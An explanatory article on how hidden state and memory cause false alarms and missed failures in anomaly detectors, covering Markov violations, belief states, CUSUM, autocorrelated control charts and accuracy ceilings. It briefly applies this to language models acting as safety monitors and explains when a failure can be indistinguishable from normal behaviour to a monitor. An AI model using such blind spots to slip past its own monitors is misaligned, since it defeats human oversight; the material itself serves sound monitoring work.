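# Hidden state and memory as a cause of false alarms and missed failures in anomaly detection

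## What does it mean for a system to have hidden state, and what does a detector assume about it?

Anomaly detection is the automatic search for times when a system behaves abnormally. Engineers use it on servers, factory equipment, robots and, more recently, AI agents. A detector, or monitor, receives a stream of readings from the system, compares them with a model of normal behaviour, and raises an alarm when the two differ too much.

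A monitor's readings rarely show a system's full condition, and the part they leave out is the system's hidden state. For example, a monitor may receive a server's processor load without knowing which jobs the server is running. When hidden state affects what happens next, earlier readings contain information that the latest one lacks, so a detector that ignores them can both flag ordinary behaviour and miss real failures.

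### The Markov property, and how hiding something breaks it

A process has the Markov property when its present state is enough to predict the next one and earlier history adds nothing. The textbook chapter by Jurafsky and Martin (2026), *Hidden Markov Models*, uses the weather: with the property, a forecaster who knows today's weather gains nothing from yesterday's. In symbols, for a sequence of states $X_0, X_1, \dots$,

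$$P(X_{t+1} \mid X_t, X_{t-1}, \dots, X_0) = P(X_{t+1} \mid X_t).$$

The next state can still be random if its probabilities depend only on the present state. In a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of an agent that picks an action at every step, these probabilities depend on the present state and the chosen action.

Whether a process is Markov depends on what one counts as its state. For example, a server might always be in one of two modes, normal or backup. At each step, it stays in normal mode with probability 0.99 and in backup mode with probability 0.90, so a normal stretch lasts 100 steps on average and a backup lasts 10. The load is high with probability 0.02 in normal mode and 0.80 during a backup. Nothing else affects the server's behavior, so anyone who can see the current mode has all the information there is about the next step.

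Over a long run, switches into backup must balance switches out of it. If $\pi$ is the share of steps in backup, then $0.01(1-\pi) = 0.10\,\pi$, which gives $\pi = 1/11$. The long-run share of high-load steps is therefore

$$\tfrac{10}{11}\times 0.02 + \tfrac{1}{11}\times 0.80 = \tfrac{1}{11} \approx 9.1\%.$$

Both shares equal 1/11 by coincidence. High load and backup mode are different conditions, because one in five high-load steps happens in normal mode.

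If the mode is hidden but the server is otherwise unchanged, the monitor receives only "high" or "low" at each step. When the load is high now, the chance that it will be high at the next step is 71.5% if it was also high one step ago, and 39.8% if it was low. The load readings are therefore non-Markovian, meaning that earlier readings still help predict the next one even when the present reading is known. They help because two high readings in a row make it more likely that a backup is running, and backups persist.

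The observed output of a Markov system is usually not Markov itself. Jurgens and Crutchfield (2021), in *Divergent Predictive States*, study processes generated by a hidden Markov chain and note that the output of such a chain "generically is not Markov". Mysore (2026), in *Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning*, gets the same effect without a hidden mode, using a sensor whose error drifts. The error at each step is a fraction $\alpha$ of the previous error plus fresh noise. The physical state and the current error together are Markov, but the agent receives only their sum, and the sequence of sums is not Markov. Mysore therefore uses "Markov violation" for a property of the observations, while the underlying dynamics remain Markov.

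### Models with a hidden part

The server is an instance of a hidden Markov model (HMM). Jurafsky and Martin define an HMM by a set of hidden states, the probabilities of moving between them, the probability of each observation in each state, and a starting distribution over the states. The model assumes that the next hidden state depends only on the current one, and that each observation depends only on the hidden state that produced it. In their example, taken from Jason Eisner, a climatologist in 2799 has no weather records for a summer in Baltimore and must work out which days were hot and which were cold from a diary of how many ice creams one man ate each day.

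An HMM describes a system that no agent acts on. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, describes a Markov system in which an agent acts but sees only partial or noisy observations. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines a POMDP by starting with an ordinary MDP, which has states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. It then adds a set of possible observations and a function $O(s', a, o)$, the probability of observing $o$ when action $a$ has led to state $s'$. The motivating example is a robot in an office building where a corridor sometimes looks like a corner. A robot that maps its latest observation straight to an action will do the same thing in all places that look alike, which Kaelbling et al. call "hardly a promising approach". Similarly, a monitor that scores each observation by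 itself gives identical observations the same score even when the hidden states differ.

Much of the hidden state that matters in practice is latent context, which changes slowly or stays fixed for a whole episode. Examples are an operating mode, a task or a permission. *RL in Latent MDPs is Tractable* (Kwon, Mannor and colleagues, 2024) treats the fixed case, in which nature draws one of $M$ possible MDPs at the start of an episode and the agent acts in it for $H$ steps without being told which one. The paper mentions undiagnosed illness in medical treatment and the unknown preferences of a recommender system's users.

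Kwon and colleagues point out that the Markov property also fails when the context never changes, even though a fixed context adds no dynamics. A variant of the server example shows why. Suppose the mode is drawn once at the start of the day, with probability 1/11 of being backup, and then stays fixed. Within either mode, successive loads are independent. But for an observer who doesn't know the mode, the chance of a high reading is 64% after one high reading and 80% after two. Because the mode never changes, a reading from a thousand steps ago can be as informative about it as the latest one.

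When the context does switch, the literature often speaks of hidden modes. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) describes hidden-mode MDPs, a special case of the POMDP with a small number of modes, each with its own stationary dynamics. One mode is active at a time, and it can be estimated only from past observations. In Amiri and Magnússon's *Reinforcement Learning in Switching Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (2025), a hidden Markov chain determines the dynamics at every step, as in the server example but with actions added. One of their examples is a communication network that moves between congested and quiet periods, where the transmitting node cannot measure the congestion directly. The static version has many names, including hidden-model MDP, contextual MDP, multi-modal MDP and concurrent MDP, all listed in *RL for Latent MDPs* (2021).

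### The belief state

In these models, a monitor can store a belief state instead of the full history. The belief state is the probability distribution over hidden states given everything observed so far. Kaelbling and colleagues explain that it is a sufficient statistic for the past, which means that once it has been computed correctly, further detail about earlier actions or observations adds no information about the system's current state. The sequence of beliefs is therefore itself Markov. Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen (2022) note in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* that the belief also stays the same size as the history grows.

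Each new observation updates the belief in two steps. The first predicts. It pushes the old belief $b_{t-1}$ through the transition probabilities to get a provisional belief about the current state before the new observation counts:

$$\bar b_t(s') = \sum_s P(s' \mid s)\, b_{t-1}(s).$$

The second step reweights each state by how well it explains the new observation $o_t$, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one:

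$$b_t(s') = \frac{P(o_t \mid s')\,\bar b_t(s')}{\sum_{s''} P(o_t \mid s'')\,\bar b_t(s'')}.$$

In a POMDP the action enters as an extra condition in both steps.

In the server example, the belief that a backup is running starts at its long-run value, 1/11, and the first prediction step leaves it unchanged. When a high reading arrives, backup gets weight $0.0909 \times 0.80 = 0.0727$ and normal gets $0.9091 \times 0.02 = 0.0182$. After rescaling, the belief in backup is 0.80. The next prediction step lowers it to $0.80 \times 0.90 + 0.20 \times 0.01 = 0.722$, because the backup may have ended. A second high reading raises it to 0.99, whereas a low reading would have lowered it to about 0.35.

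For this server, each prediction step moves the monitor's belief about the mode 11% of the way back towards 1/11. Without new readings, the effect of past readings on that belief would halve in about six steps.

An unremarkable observation can also change an agent's belief about the hidden state. Kaelbling and colleagues put an agent in a row of four cells, where the third from the west is a goal it can recognise and the other three look identical. At the start, the agent considers those three equally likely. Each attempt to move east succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise moves it west, but it stays where it is if it would hit a wall. If it sees a non-goal cell after each of two attempts to move east, the probability it assigns to being in the easternmost cell rises from 0.333 to 0.736.

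Updating the belief takes little computation. With $N$ hidden states there are $N^T$ possible hidden paths behind $T$ observations, but the forward algorithm that Jurafsky and Martin present, which is the same update without the rescaling, takes on the order of $N^2$ operations per step. However, Jurgens and Crutchfield stress that even a chain with finitely many states generically gives rise to infinitely many distinct beliefs. The server's belief is a single number between 0 and 1, but no finite list covers all the values it can take, so a monitor with a finite set of internal states can only approximate it.

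A larger obstacle is that the update requires the transition and observation probabilities. Amiri and Magnússon argue that belief methods are inapplicable when these are unknown. They prove that for any method of guessing which of $m$ modes is active, there is some system in which it is right only $1/m$ of the time, no better than chance. But the system in their proof draws a new mode at random at every step, and all its modes behave identically, so the mode can't be inferred from the observations and ignoring it doesn't make forecasts worse. The theorem is a bigger problem for an agent that needs to identify the mode than for a monitor that needs to predict the next reading, since two models that assign the same probabilities to every sequence of readings also make the same forecasts. Standard algorithms can fit an HMM to unlabelled sequences, but they can't guarantee that the fitted modes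 are the real ones or that the training data contained every mode the system has.

### From a score to an alarm

An anomaly score is a number that says how unusual an observation or sequence looks, and the detector raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. One common recipe is to predict the next observation and measure how wrong the prediction was. Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, do this for simulated robots and other control tasks: several trained models each predict the observation at time $t$, and the score is the average absolute distance between the predictions and what actually arrived. For readings such as the server's, with only a few possible values, the natural score is surprise,

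$$a_t = -\log P(o_t \mid \text{whatever the detector conditions on}),$$

which is large when the model gave the observation a low probability.

The false positive rate is the share of normal cases that the detector flags, and the miss rate is the share of real failures that raise no alarm. Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate and usually raises the miss rate. A false positive rate is hard to interpret without knowing what counts as a case. If a detector flags 0.1% of normal steps and the alarms are independent, it will raise at least one false alarm in 63% of normal sessions of 1,000 steps. Hidden state tends to make alarms cluster, so a per-session rate calculated this way may be wrong.

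To compare scores without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a random anomalous case scores above a random normal one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect score is 1. Researchers also need to state what counts as a case when they report the AUROC. Danesh and Fern label each time step as normal or anomalous, compute the AUROC within each test run, and average over runs. They also report detection delay, the time between the start of an anomaly and the alarm, which the AUROC does not measure.

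Some failures never produce one dramatic score. A sensor that drifts slowly may look only slightly wrong at every step. For these there is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954. It adds up small deviations over time and alarms when the sum crosses a threshold. In its one-sided form,

$$S_0 = 0, \qquad S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - k), \qquad \text{alarm when } S_t > h.$$

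Here $x_t$ is the deviation at step $t$, for instance the anomaly score minus its normal average, and $k$ is an allowance that the detector subtracts at each step so that ordinary noise doesn't accumulate. The maximum with zero keeps the sum from going negative during a long quiet spell, which would delay the alarm for a later failure. With $k = 0.5$ and $h = 2$, deviations of 1.2, 0.9, 0.3, 1.4 and 1.1 give sums of 0.7, 1.1, 0.9, 1.8 and 2.4, so the alarm comes at the fifth step although no single deviation reached 2.

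Danesh and Fern use CUSUM, a running sum of deviations, to turn their scores into alarms. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Dynamically Varying Environments* (2020) describes learning agents that use it to detect changes in the hidden context so that they can switch to a suitable model. The sum can't by itself distinguish a failure from an ordinary change of mode. CUSUM keeps only a total of past deviations, so if the score going into it ignores the hidden mode, the resulting errors carry over into the sum.

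### How much of the past a score uses

Anomaly scores fall into four kinds by what they condition on, and each choice implies an assumption about hidden state. A score based on the current observation alone assumes that every step is an independent draw. A single-transition score compares the current observation with the previous one, which is enough if the observations are Markov. A fixed-window score uses the last $k$ observations and assumes that older ones no longer matter. A full-history score uses all the observations so far, through a belief state or a learned substitute.

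For the server, the four kinds assign quite different probabilities to the same event, a high-load reading at the current step:

| The score conditions on | Earlier readings, oldest first | Probability of high load now |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing earlier | any | 9.1% |
| One earlier reading | low | 4.2% |
| One earlier reading | high | 58.3% |
| Two earlier readings | low, low | 3.2% |
| Two earlier readings | high, low | 26.8% |
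| Two earlier readings | low, high | 39.8% |
| Two earlier readings | high, high | 71.5% |
| Whole history | long run of low | 3.0% |
| Whole history | long run of high | 72.0% |
| Whole history | long run of high, then one low | 47.3% |

Most of the gain comes from adding one earlier reading, and after two high readings the forecast is within a percentage point of its maximum. The two-reading window does worse when a single low reading interrupts a long backup. It then contains only "high, low" and gives a forecast of 26.8%, while the full history gives 47.3%. The full history includes the earlier high readings, which make it more likely that the backup is continuing despite the low one.

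Danesh and Fern built predictors of three of these kinds. Their random forest takes a window of recent observations. Their main model is a recurrent network, which carries a fixed-size memory from step to step instead of the full history, and they also tested it without the memory. They added the memory because the observations may not fully capture the state in the problems they had in mind. The network has to learn from examples of normal behaviour what to keep in memory, whereas the server's belief update follows from four known probabilities.

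## Why does a detector that ignores history flag ordinary behaviour?

A detector that ignores history can have the correct long-run frequency for every reading and still raise far too many false alarms when it combines readings. If it treats them as independent, it greatly underestimates how often unusual readings occur in a row and how much an average over many readings varies.

### Runs of unusual readings

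Suppose an operator wants the server's detector to flag fewer than one in a thousand normal three-step windows. All the operator knows is that the load is high on 1/11 of steps. If steps were independent, three high steps in a row would have probability

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{11}\right)^3 \approx 0.00075,$$

so an alarm on three high steps in a row seems to meet the target.

In the true system, each high reading makes the next one more likely. The chance is 1/11 for the first, 0.583 for the second and 0.715 for the third, so the whole run has probability

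$$0.0909 \times 0.583 \times 0.715 \approx 0.038,$$

about 50 times the operator's figure. The alarm goes off in 3.8% of windows while the server does nothing but its normal work.

| High steps in a row | Probability if steps were independent | True probability | Ratio | Belief in backup after the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.091 | 0.091 | 1 | 80.0% |
| 2 | 0.0083 | 0.053 | 6.4 | 99.0% |
| 3 | 0.00075 | 0.038 | 50 | 99.7% |
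| 4 | 0.000068 | 0.027 | 400 | 99.7% |

A detector with a belief state gives these runs much lower scores. After three high readings, it assigns backup mode a probability of 99.7%, which the prediction step lowers to 89.7%. The next high reading then has probability $0.897 \times 0.80 + 0.103 \times 0.02 \approx 0.72$ and a surprise score of 0.33, using natural logarithms. A detector that ignores history gives the same reading a score of 2.4, and adds 2.4 for each further high reading until the backup ends.

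The false alarms also bunch together. On average, 1,000 normal steps contain about 38 windows with three high readings, grouped into only about 11 separate runs. An operator who assumed the readings were independent would have planned for less than one.

Using a belief state doesn't remove all surprise. After a long quiet spell, the predicted chance of a high reading is only 3.0%, so the first high reading scores 3.5, compared with 2.4 from the detector without history. If the load stays high, the next two readings score 1.4 and 0.4. The score is highest at the first sign of a change of mode, so a threshold of 3 would still produce false alarms at the start of many backups.

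### Averages that wander

Many monitors compare an average over a window with its normal value. How far the average should stray depends on whether the errors in it cancel out. The standard example of errors that cancel slowly is first-order autoregressive noise, or AR(1) noise, the kind of error in Mysore's drifting sensor:

$$\varepsilon_t = \varphi\,\varepsilon_{t-1} + \eta_t.$$

Here $\varphi$ is the fraction of each error that carries over to the next step, and $\eta_t$ is the fresh noise. Errors $h$ steps apart have correlation $\varphi^h$, so when $\varphi$ is positive, a reading above the mean tends to have neighbours above the mean.

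For noise with variance $\sigma^2$ and non-negative correlations $\rho_h$ between readings $h$ steps apart, Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz (2022), in *Detecting A Single Change-point*, give a bound on the variance of an average of $m$ readings:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar X) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{m}\Big(1 + 2\sum_{h=1}^{\infty}\rho_h\Big).$$

The bound is close when the window is long compared with the range of the correlations. For AR(1) noise, the sum is $\varphi/(1-\varphi)$ and the bracket becomes $(1+\varphi)/(1-\varphi)$, which is 3 at $\varphi = 0.5$ and 19 at $\varphi = 0.9$. With $\varphi = 0.9$, 1,000 readings determine the mean about as well as 53 independent ones.

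A two-sided test at the 5% level raises an alarm when the average is more than 1.96 standard errors from its normal value. If the detector computes the standard error as though readings were independent, the true standard error at $\varphi = 0.5$ is $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$ times larger. The threshold is then only 1.13 true standard errors from the normal value, and a normally distributed variable falls outside that range 26% of the time. The table gives the same calculation for other values of $\varphi$, for one long window.

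| $\varphi$ | Variance of a long average, relative to independence | False positive rate of a nominal 5% test | Threshold needed for a true 5%, in naive standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5% | 1.96 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 11% | 2.40 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 26% | 3.39 |
| 0.7 | 5.7 | 41% | 4.67 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 65% | 8.54 |

Negative autocorrelation has the opposite effect because the errors cancel faster than independent errors would. At $\varphi = -0.5$, the same test raises an alarm only 0.07% of the time.

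The server's hidden mode increases the variance of average load, as AR(1) noise would. The correlation between loads $h$ steps apart is $0.61 \times 0.89^h$, so the variance of a long average is about 10.8 times what it would be if loads were independent. Suppose a dashboard shows the share of high-load steps in each window of 1,000. If loads were independent, 95% of normal windows should fall between 7.3% and 10.9%. Roughly 55% actually fall outside that range, because some windows contain several long backups and others hardly any.

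Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz measured the effect in simulation, using a test that is also called CUSUM but differs from Page's running sum. For every possible change point in a finished series, it compares the mean before with the mean after, rescales the difference, and takes the largest result. They generated series with AR(1) noise and no change, and used the threshold that gives 5% false positives when noise is independent. The false positive rate rose substantially with $\varphi$. The rates differ from those in the table above because the largest of many correlated comparisons behaves differently from a single average. When they multiplied the threshold by $\sqrt{(1+\varphi)/(1-\varphi)}$, the rate stayed at or below 5%. It was slightly too low near $\varphi = 1$, where more of the segments are too short for the bound to be accurate.

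Analysts often estimate $\sigma$ from the differences between successive readings, because a single jump in the mean hardly affects them. But under positive autocorrelation, successive readings are close together, so this method underestimates the variance, giving $(1-\varphi)\sigma^2$ on average instead of $\sigma^2$. The detector's threshold is then too small, and a long average already varies more than it would if the readings were independent. With both errors, a nominal 5% test on a long average has a false positive rate of 42% at $\varphi = 0.5$ and 89% at $\varphi = 0.9$.

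### What happened on factory control charts

Factories had this problem long before anyone monitored servers. In the 1920s, Walter Shewhart developed the control chart, which plots measurements over time between an upper and a lower limit. When a point falls outside the limits, engineers look for a cause. The limits are usually three standard deviations either side of the mean. If readings are independent and normally distributed, about one ordinary reading in 370 falls outside them.

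One of Shewhart's own examples shows how dependence between successive measurements can misplace the control limits. In a 1931 book, he averaged 204 measurements of the electrical resistance of an insulating material in groups of four and found 8 of the 51 averages outside his limits. Wieringa (1998), in *Control Charts for Monitoring the Mean of AR(1) Data*, reanalysed the measurements and found that an AR(1) model with $\varphi$ of about 0.55 fitted them well. When the model accounted for the dependence, only two or three individual measurements looked suspect.

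Wieringa closely reproduced Shewhart's limits by estimating the spread from the variation within each group of four measurements. With $\varphi = 0.55$, this estimate of the variance is about 40% too low, because neighbouring measurements resemble each other. The group averages also have about 2.2 times the variance they would have if the measurements were independent. Limits that should lie three standard deviations from the mean therefore lie only about 1.6 from it. Ordinary variation alone would put around 12% of the averages outside these limits, or about six of the 51, compared with the eight that Shewhart found.

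But the eight alarms may not have been false. Shewhart reported that further research found causes of the variation, and that once these were removed, all the readings stayed within much tighter limits. Those causes may also have produced the correlation. If so, a model that treats the correlation as normal also treats part of the fault as normal, and a low alarm count doesn't prove that the model is right.

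Ignoring dependence doesn't always increase false alarms. If an engineer estimates the spread from a whole long record and checks readings one at a time, the false alarm rate stays at 0.27%, because dependence doesn't change how often a single reading is extreme. The alarms come in clusters, with longer gaps between clusters. Wieringa cites a 1995 proof by Schmid that, for normally distributed processes, the average wait for the first false alarm is longer when readings are correlated than when they are independent.

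The same contrast appears when a chart combines several variables in one score. Vanhatalo and Kulahci (2015), in *The Effect of Autocorrelation on the Hotelling T2 Control Chart*, simulated 100,000 series of 500 readings of two variables for each setting and calculated the limit that would give a false alarm rate of 0.27%. Stronger autocorrelation lowered this limit when they estimated the spread from the whole series, but positive autocorrelation made it much higher when they used successive differences. A chart that uses successive differences and keeps the textbook limit can therefore give very frequent false alarms on positively autocorrelated data.

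Alwan and Roberts (1995), in *The Problem of Misplaced Control Limits*, examined 235 quality-control applications and concluded that violations of the control charts' assumptions are "the rule rather than the exception". Independence is one of those assumptions, but their count covers violations of any of them, so it doesn't give the share of charts with a dependence problem. Winkel and Zhang, in *Serial Correlation of Quality Control Data*, note reports of autocorrelation in biochemical control data from medical laboratories and warn that it may raise the rate of false alarms and lower the rate of true ones.

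Faster sensors make dependence between readings more common. *Model Based Level Shift Detection in Autocorrelated Data Streams Using a Moving Window* (Larsen, Stockmarr and colleagues, 2019) explains that a process needs time to absorb a disturbance, and that a sensor which samples faster than this records the same disturbance several times. For example, if an AR(1) process has $\varphi = 0.5$ between readings one minute apart, reading it every six seconds raises $\varphi$ to 0.93. This gives ten times as many readings, but the variance of an hourly average falls by only about 4%. A detector that treats the new readings as independent will compute a standard error less than a third of its previous value, and false alarms will rise sharply although the process has not changed.

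Zwetsloot, Jones-Farmer and Woodall (2024), in *Monitoring univariate processes using control charts*, say that manufacturers are generally sampling more often. Engineers can reduce the resulting autocorrelation by averaging readings over longer intervals, but Zwetsloot et al. caution that this loses information.

### Long memory and spurious breaks

All of these corrections assume that correlations fall quickly enough for their sum to be finite. In a long-memory process, the correlation between readings $h$ steps apart falls only as a power of $h$, so slowly that the sum keeps growing as the window gets longer. No single factor can then correct the threshold for every window length.

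Long-lasting correlations are a practical concern in computer networks. Ellens, Kuhn and colleagues (2018), in *Changepoint Detection for Dependent Gaussian Sequences*, cite evidence that network traffic has non-negligible correlations over a broad range of time scales. Hidden contexts can produce similar correlations when some last minutes, others days and others whole seasons.

Fractional Gaussian noise is a standard model of long memory. Its persistence depends on a number $H$ between 0.5 and 1. With $H = 0.8$, neighbouring readings have correlation 0.52, so over one step the series looks much like AR(1) noise with $\varphi = 0.5$. But readings 100 steps apart still have correlation 0.08, while in the AR(1) noise their correlation is practically zero.

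A test for change can compare the mean of the first half of a window of $n$ readings with that of the second half. For this noise, the variance of the difference is about $0.48\,(n/2)^{0.6}$ times what it would be if the readings were independent. This factor is about 5 for 100 readings and 80 for 10,000. The table shows how often a nominal 5% test reports a change when there is none. In the last column, the analyst has tried to correct the threshold by assuming AR(1) noise with the observed correlation of 0.52 between neighbouring readings.

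| Readings in the window | False positive rate, threshold for independent noise | False positive rate, threshold corrected for AR(1) noise |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 38% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 66% | 44% |
| 10,000 | 83% | 70% |

In econometrics, a structural break test checks whether the level or coefficients of a series changed at some date. If the test rejects the hypothesis of no change only because the series wanders slowly, the result is called a spurious break. Lengthening the window pushes the false positive rate towards 100%, even though more data usually makes a test more reliable. An analyst who checks only the correlation between neighbouring points won't see the problem, because it comes from many small correlations between distant points.

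### Model the dependence or raise the threshold

The standard remedies are either to model the dependence and chart only the model's prediction errors, or to keep charting the readings and adjust the limits.

Alwan and Roberts proposed charting the prediction errors, or residuals, in 1988. An engineer fits a time-series model to data from normal operation and uses it to predict each reading from earlier ones. For AR(1) readings with mean $\mu$, the residual is

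$$e_t = x_t - \big[\mu + \varphi\,(x_{t-1} - \mu)\big].$$

If the model is right, the residuals in normal operation are independent and the standard limits are valid again. The server's belief update serves the same purpose for a system with hidden modes, since it also predicts each new reading from history before scoring it.

Polunchenko and Raghavan (2017), in *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure*, show that if the analyst knows $\varphi$ and the change affects only the mean, the test on AR(1) data reduces to the ordinary test on independent data. In practice the engineer has to estimate $\varphi$, and an underestimate brings many of the false alarms back. If the true value is 0.9 and the model uses 0.7, a long average of the residuals has 7.4 times the variance that independence implies, so a nominal 5% test on that average has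 a false positive rate of 47%.

People commonly object that residual charts are harder to read. Larsen and colleagues point out that residuals don't carry the same meaning as the original data. A plant operator may know what a resistance of 4,900 megohms means for the product, but a residual of 300 means little without the model's prediction beside it. A more important drawback, according to Larsen et al., is that residuals can hide a lasting shift once the predictions have adapted to it.

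Some designs make the charts easier to read. Alwan and Roberts paired their residual chart with a "common-cause" chart that shows the ordinary movement the model has captured. Wardell, Moskowitz and Plante (1992), in *Control Charts in the Presence of Data Correlation*, compared this pair with traditional charts and also explored putting limits on the common-cause chart. *SPC with correlated observations for the chemical and process industries* (1995) presents a chart whose centre line follows a weighted average of past readings and whose limits also vary. The operator sees the readings in their original units, and an alarm means that a reading is too far from the value predicted from recent readings.

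Raising the threshold is simpler and avoids the problem of interpretation. It also loses little power up to moderate autocorrelation. Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz tested this on series of 80 readings with a shift of two standard deviations after reading 20, setting every threshold to give a 1% false positive rate under the true noise. The CUSUM test that ignored correlation did almost as well as the test built on the correct model until $\varphi$ reached about 0.7, but lost much of its power above that. Dependence is strong in the server example, where the operator would have to wait for 15 high steps in a row instead of three to keep false alarms below one in a thousand windows by lengthening the run alone.

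The operator also has to choose which measure of false alarms the threshold should control. The usual choice is the average time until the first false alarm, but two detectors with the same average can differ in how much their false alarms cluster. Ellens and colleagues give the example of a hospital monitoring many patients at once, where a burst of false alarms could exceed what the staff can handle. They instead set thresholds that keep the probability of a false alarm in any given window near a chosen level, and they derive these thresholds for normally distributed data with known correlations.

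The documentation of the statistics software SAS describes considerable disagreement about how to handle autocorrelated process data. One view is that engineers should continuously adjust a process that drifts for known and unavoidable reasons, instead of waiting for an alarm. For those who do rely on alarms, whether to chart the readings or the residuals depends partly on the fault. *Assignable causes and autocorrelation: control charts for observations or residuals?* argues that a fault often passes through the same inertia as ordinary disturbances. It then builds up gradually in the readings, and a chart of the readings can be effective if the fault is large enough relative to that inertia.

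## Why does the same blindness hide real failures?

A monitor can tell a failure from normal operation only if the two differ in the readings it uses. Ignoring history removes some of those differences. Sometimes it removes all of them, and then no scoring rule, threshold or amount of training will help.

### A ceiling on accuracy

Let $P_0$ be the probability distribution of the monitor's input during normal operation, and $P_1$ the distribution during some particular failure. The total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference in probability that the two can assign to the same event:

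$$\mathrm{TV}(P_0,P_1) = \max_A\,[P_1(A)-P_0(A)] = \tfrac12\sum_x |P_1(x)-P_0(x)|.$$

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never produce the same input. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, uses it to limit a monitor's balanced accuracy (BA), which is the average of the share of failures it flags and the share of normal cases it passes. If failures and normal cases are equally likely, this is simply the chance of a correct verdict. For every monitor,

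$$\mathrm{BA} \le \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{TV}(P_0,P_1).$$

To prove this, let $A$ be the set of inputs that trigger an alarm. The monitor flags a share $P_1(A)$ of failures and passes a share $1-P_0(A)$ of normal cases, so

$$\mathrm{BA} = \tfrac12\,[P_1(A) + 1 - P_0(A)] = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,[P_1(A)-P_0(A)],$$

and by definition the last bracket can't exceed the TV. A monitor that raises an alarm exactly when the input is more probable under $P_1$ than under $P_0$ reaches the ceiling. Choosing alarms partly at random doesn't help, because it only averages the accuracies of monitors that already obey the bound. Put in terms of errors, the false positive rate and the miss rate must add up to at least $1-\mathrm{TV}$.

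Xu notes that the inequality is classical, and the paper's experiments apply it to language models acting as safety monitors. Xu also proves a version for monitors that can use only some alarm sets. A monitor that keeps only the latest reading is one of these, because it must treat all histories that end in the same reading alike. A maximum over fewer sets can't be larger, so discarding history can lower the TV but can't raise it.

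Suppose a machine normally prints the results of fair coin tosses. When it fails, it repeats its last symbol with probability 0.9, but heads and tails are still equally common overall. A monitor that receives only one symbol sees heads half the time in both cases, so the total variation distance (TV) is 0 and the accuracy ceiling is 50%. With two symbols, the probability of a matching pair is 0.5 for the normal machine and 0.9 for the failed one, so the TV is 0.4 and the ceiling is 70%. For longer sequences, the best rule is to count the switches between heads and tails and raise an alarm when there are few.

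| Symbols in the input | Alarm if switches are at most | Failures flagged | Normal cases flagged | TV | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (no useful rule) | – | – | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 0 | 90% | 50% | 0.40 | 70% |
| 3 | 0 | 81% | 25% | 0.56 | 78% |
| 10 | 2 | 95% | 9% | 0.86 | 93% |
| 20 | 5 | 99% | 3% | 0.96 | 98% |

Adding up single-symbol scores over time doesn't raise accuracy above 50%. Under the normal model every symbol has probability 0.5, so each one gets the same surprise score whichever machine printed it, and a CUSUM of those scores receives identical input from both. With ten symbols, a monitor that uses only the last one is wrong 50% of the time. The best possible monitor would still be wrong 7% of the time, so the other 43 percentage points come from ignoring the first nine symbols.

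Faults in power systems can resemble the failed coin, because the signal they add depends on its own past. Sun and Zou (2023), in *Quickest Change Detection in Autoregressive Models*, study readings that are independent noise until a hidden autoregressive disturbance is added. The disturbance also makes the readings more variable, so even a single reading gives slight evidence of a fault here. Their detector calculates how probable each reading is given the earlier ones, using a recursive update much like the belief state's, and adds up the evidence with a CUSUM. They prove that its worst-case detection delay approaches the shortest possible as the allowed false-alarm rate falls toward zero.

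### A fault that looks normal in another mode

When a system has several modes, a detector trained on all of them together accepts anything that is normal in at least one. *Out of Context* (2026) gives the example of someone patrolling a building at night, which is normal for a member of staff but not for an unknown person. The difference is authorisation, a latent context that the movements alone don't reveal.

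Chemical plants have this problem when they switch between products. Islam and Carden (2026), in *Product-Aware Deep Autoencoders for Robust Process Monitoring in Multi-Product Cyber-Physical Systems*, tested it on the Tennessee Eastman Process, a standard plant simulation, using 52 variables and three modes with product ratios of 50:50, 90:10 and 10:90. Their detectors were autoencoders, neural networks that compress a reading and then try to reconstruct it, and the reconstruction error was the anomaly score. They trained one network on all three modes and three others on one mode each.

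Islam and Carden used data from mode changes to represent an attack that pushes the plant into the wrong operating state. The shared network missed the deviation in 77.8% of scenarios, while the mode-specific networks detected it in all of them. The two designs performed about equally well on the simulator's 28 standard fault types, so the shared network's weakness is fairly specific to behaviour that belongs to another mode. The mode-specific design also needs information about which mode the plant should be in, or it will raise an alarm at every legitimate mode change.

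In ship monitoring, the context itself may be false. Vessels broadcast their position, speed and status through the Automatic Identification System. *Context-Aware Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection in Maritime Surveillance* (2026) describes two fishing boats of the same type on very similar tracks, one reporting that it is fishing and the other that it is merely under way. The track is ordinary, and only its mismatch with the reported status suggests a falsified report. According to the paper, giving a standard autoencoder the status as an extra input doesn't help much, because the network learns to reconstruct every combination well. The paper instead uses separate thresholds or separate decoders for different contexts.

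A monitor with the full load history can still miss a failure. Suppose a runaway program on the example server makes the load high on 80% of steps and tends to run for as long as a backup. Its load readings then have the same distribution as a backup's, so the TV between the two is 0 even over the full history. To tell them apart, the monitor would need other information, such as the backup schedule.

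### How remedies for false alarms cause misses

The operator who wanted fewer than one false alarm in a thousand windows had to wait for 15 high steps in a row instead of three. Suppose the runaway program now keeps running until someone stops it. If each step is high with probability $p$, the average wait for $k$ high steps in a row is

$$\frac{1-p^k}{(1-p)\,p^k}.$$

For $p = 0.8$, this is about 5 steps when $k=3$ and 137 when $k=15$. If the program crashes the server within 14 steps of a quiet spell, the rule with $k=15$ never raises an alarm.

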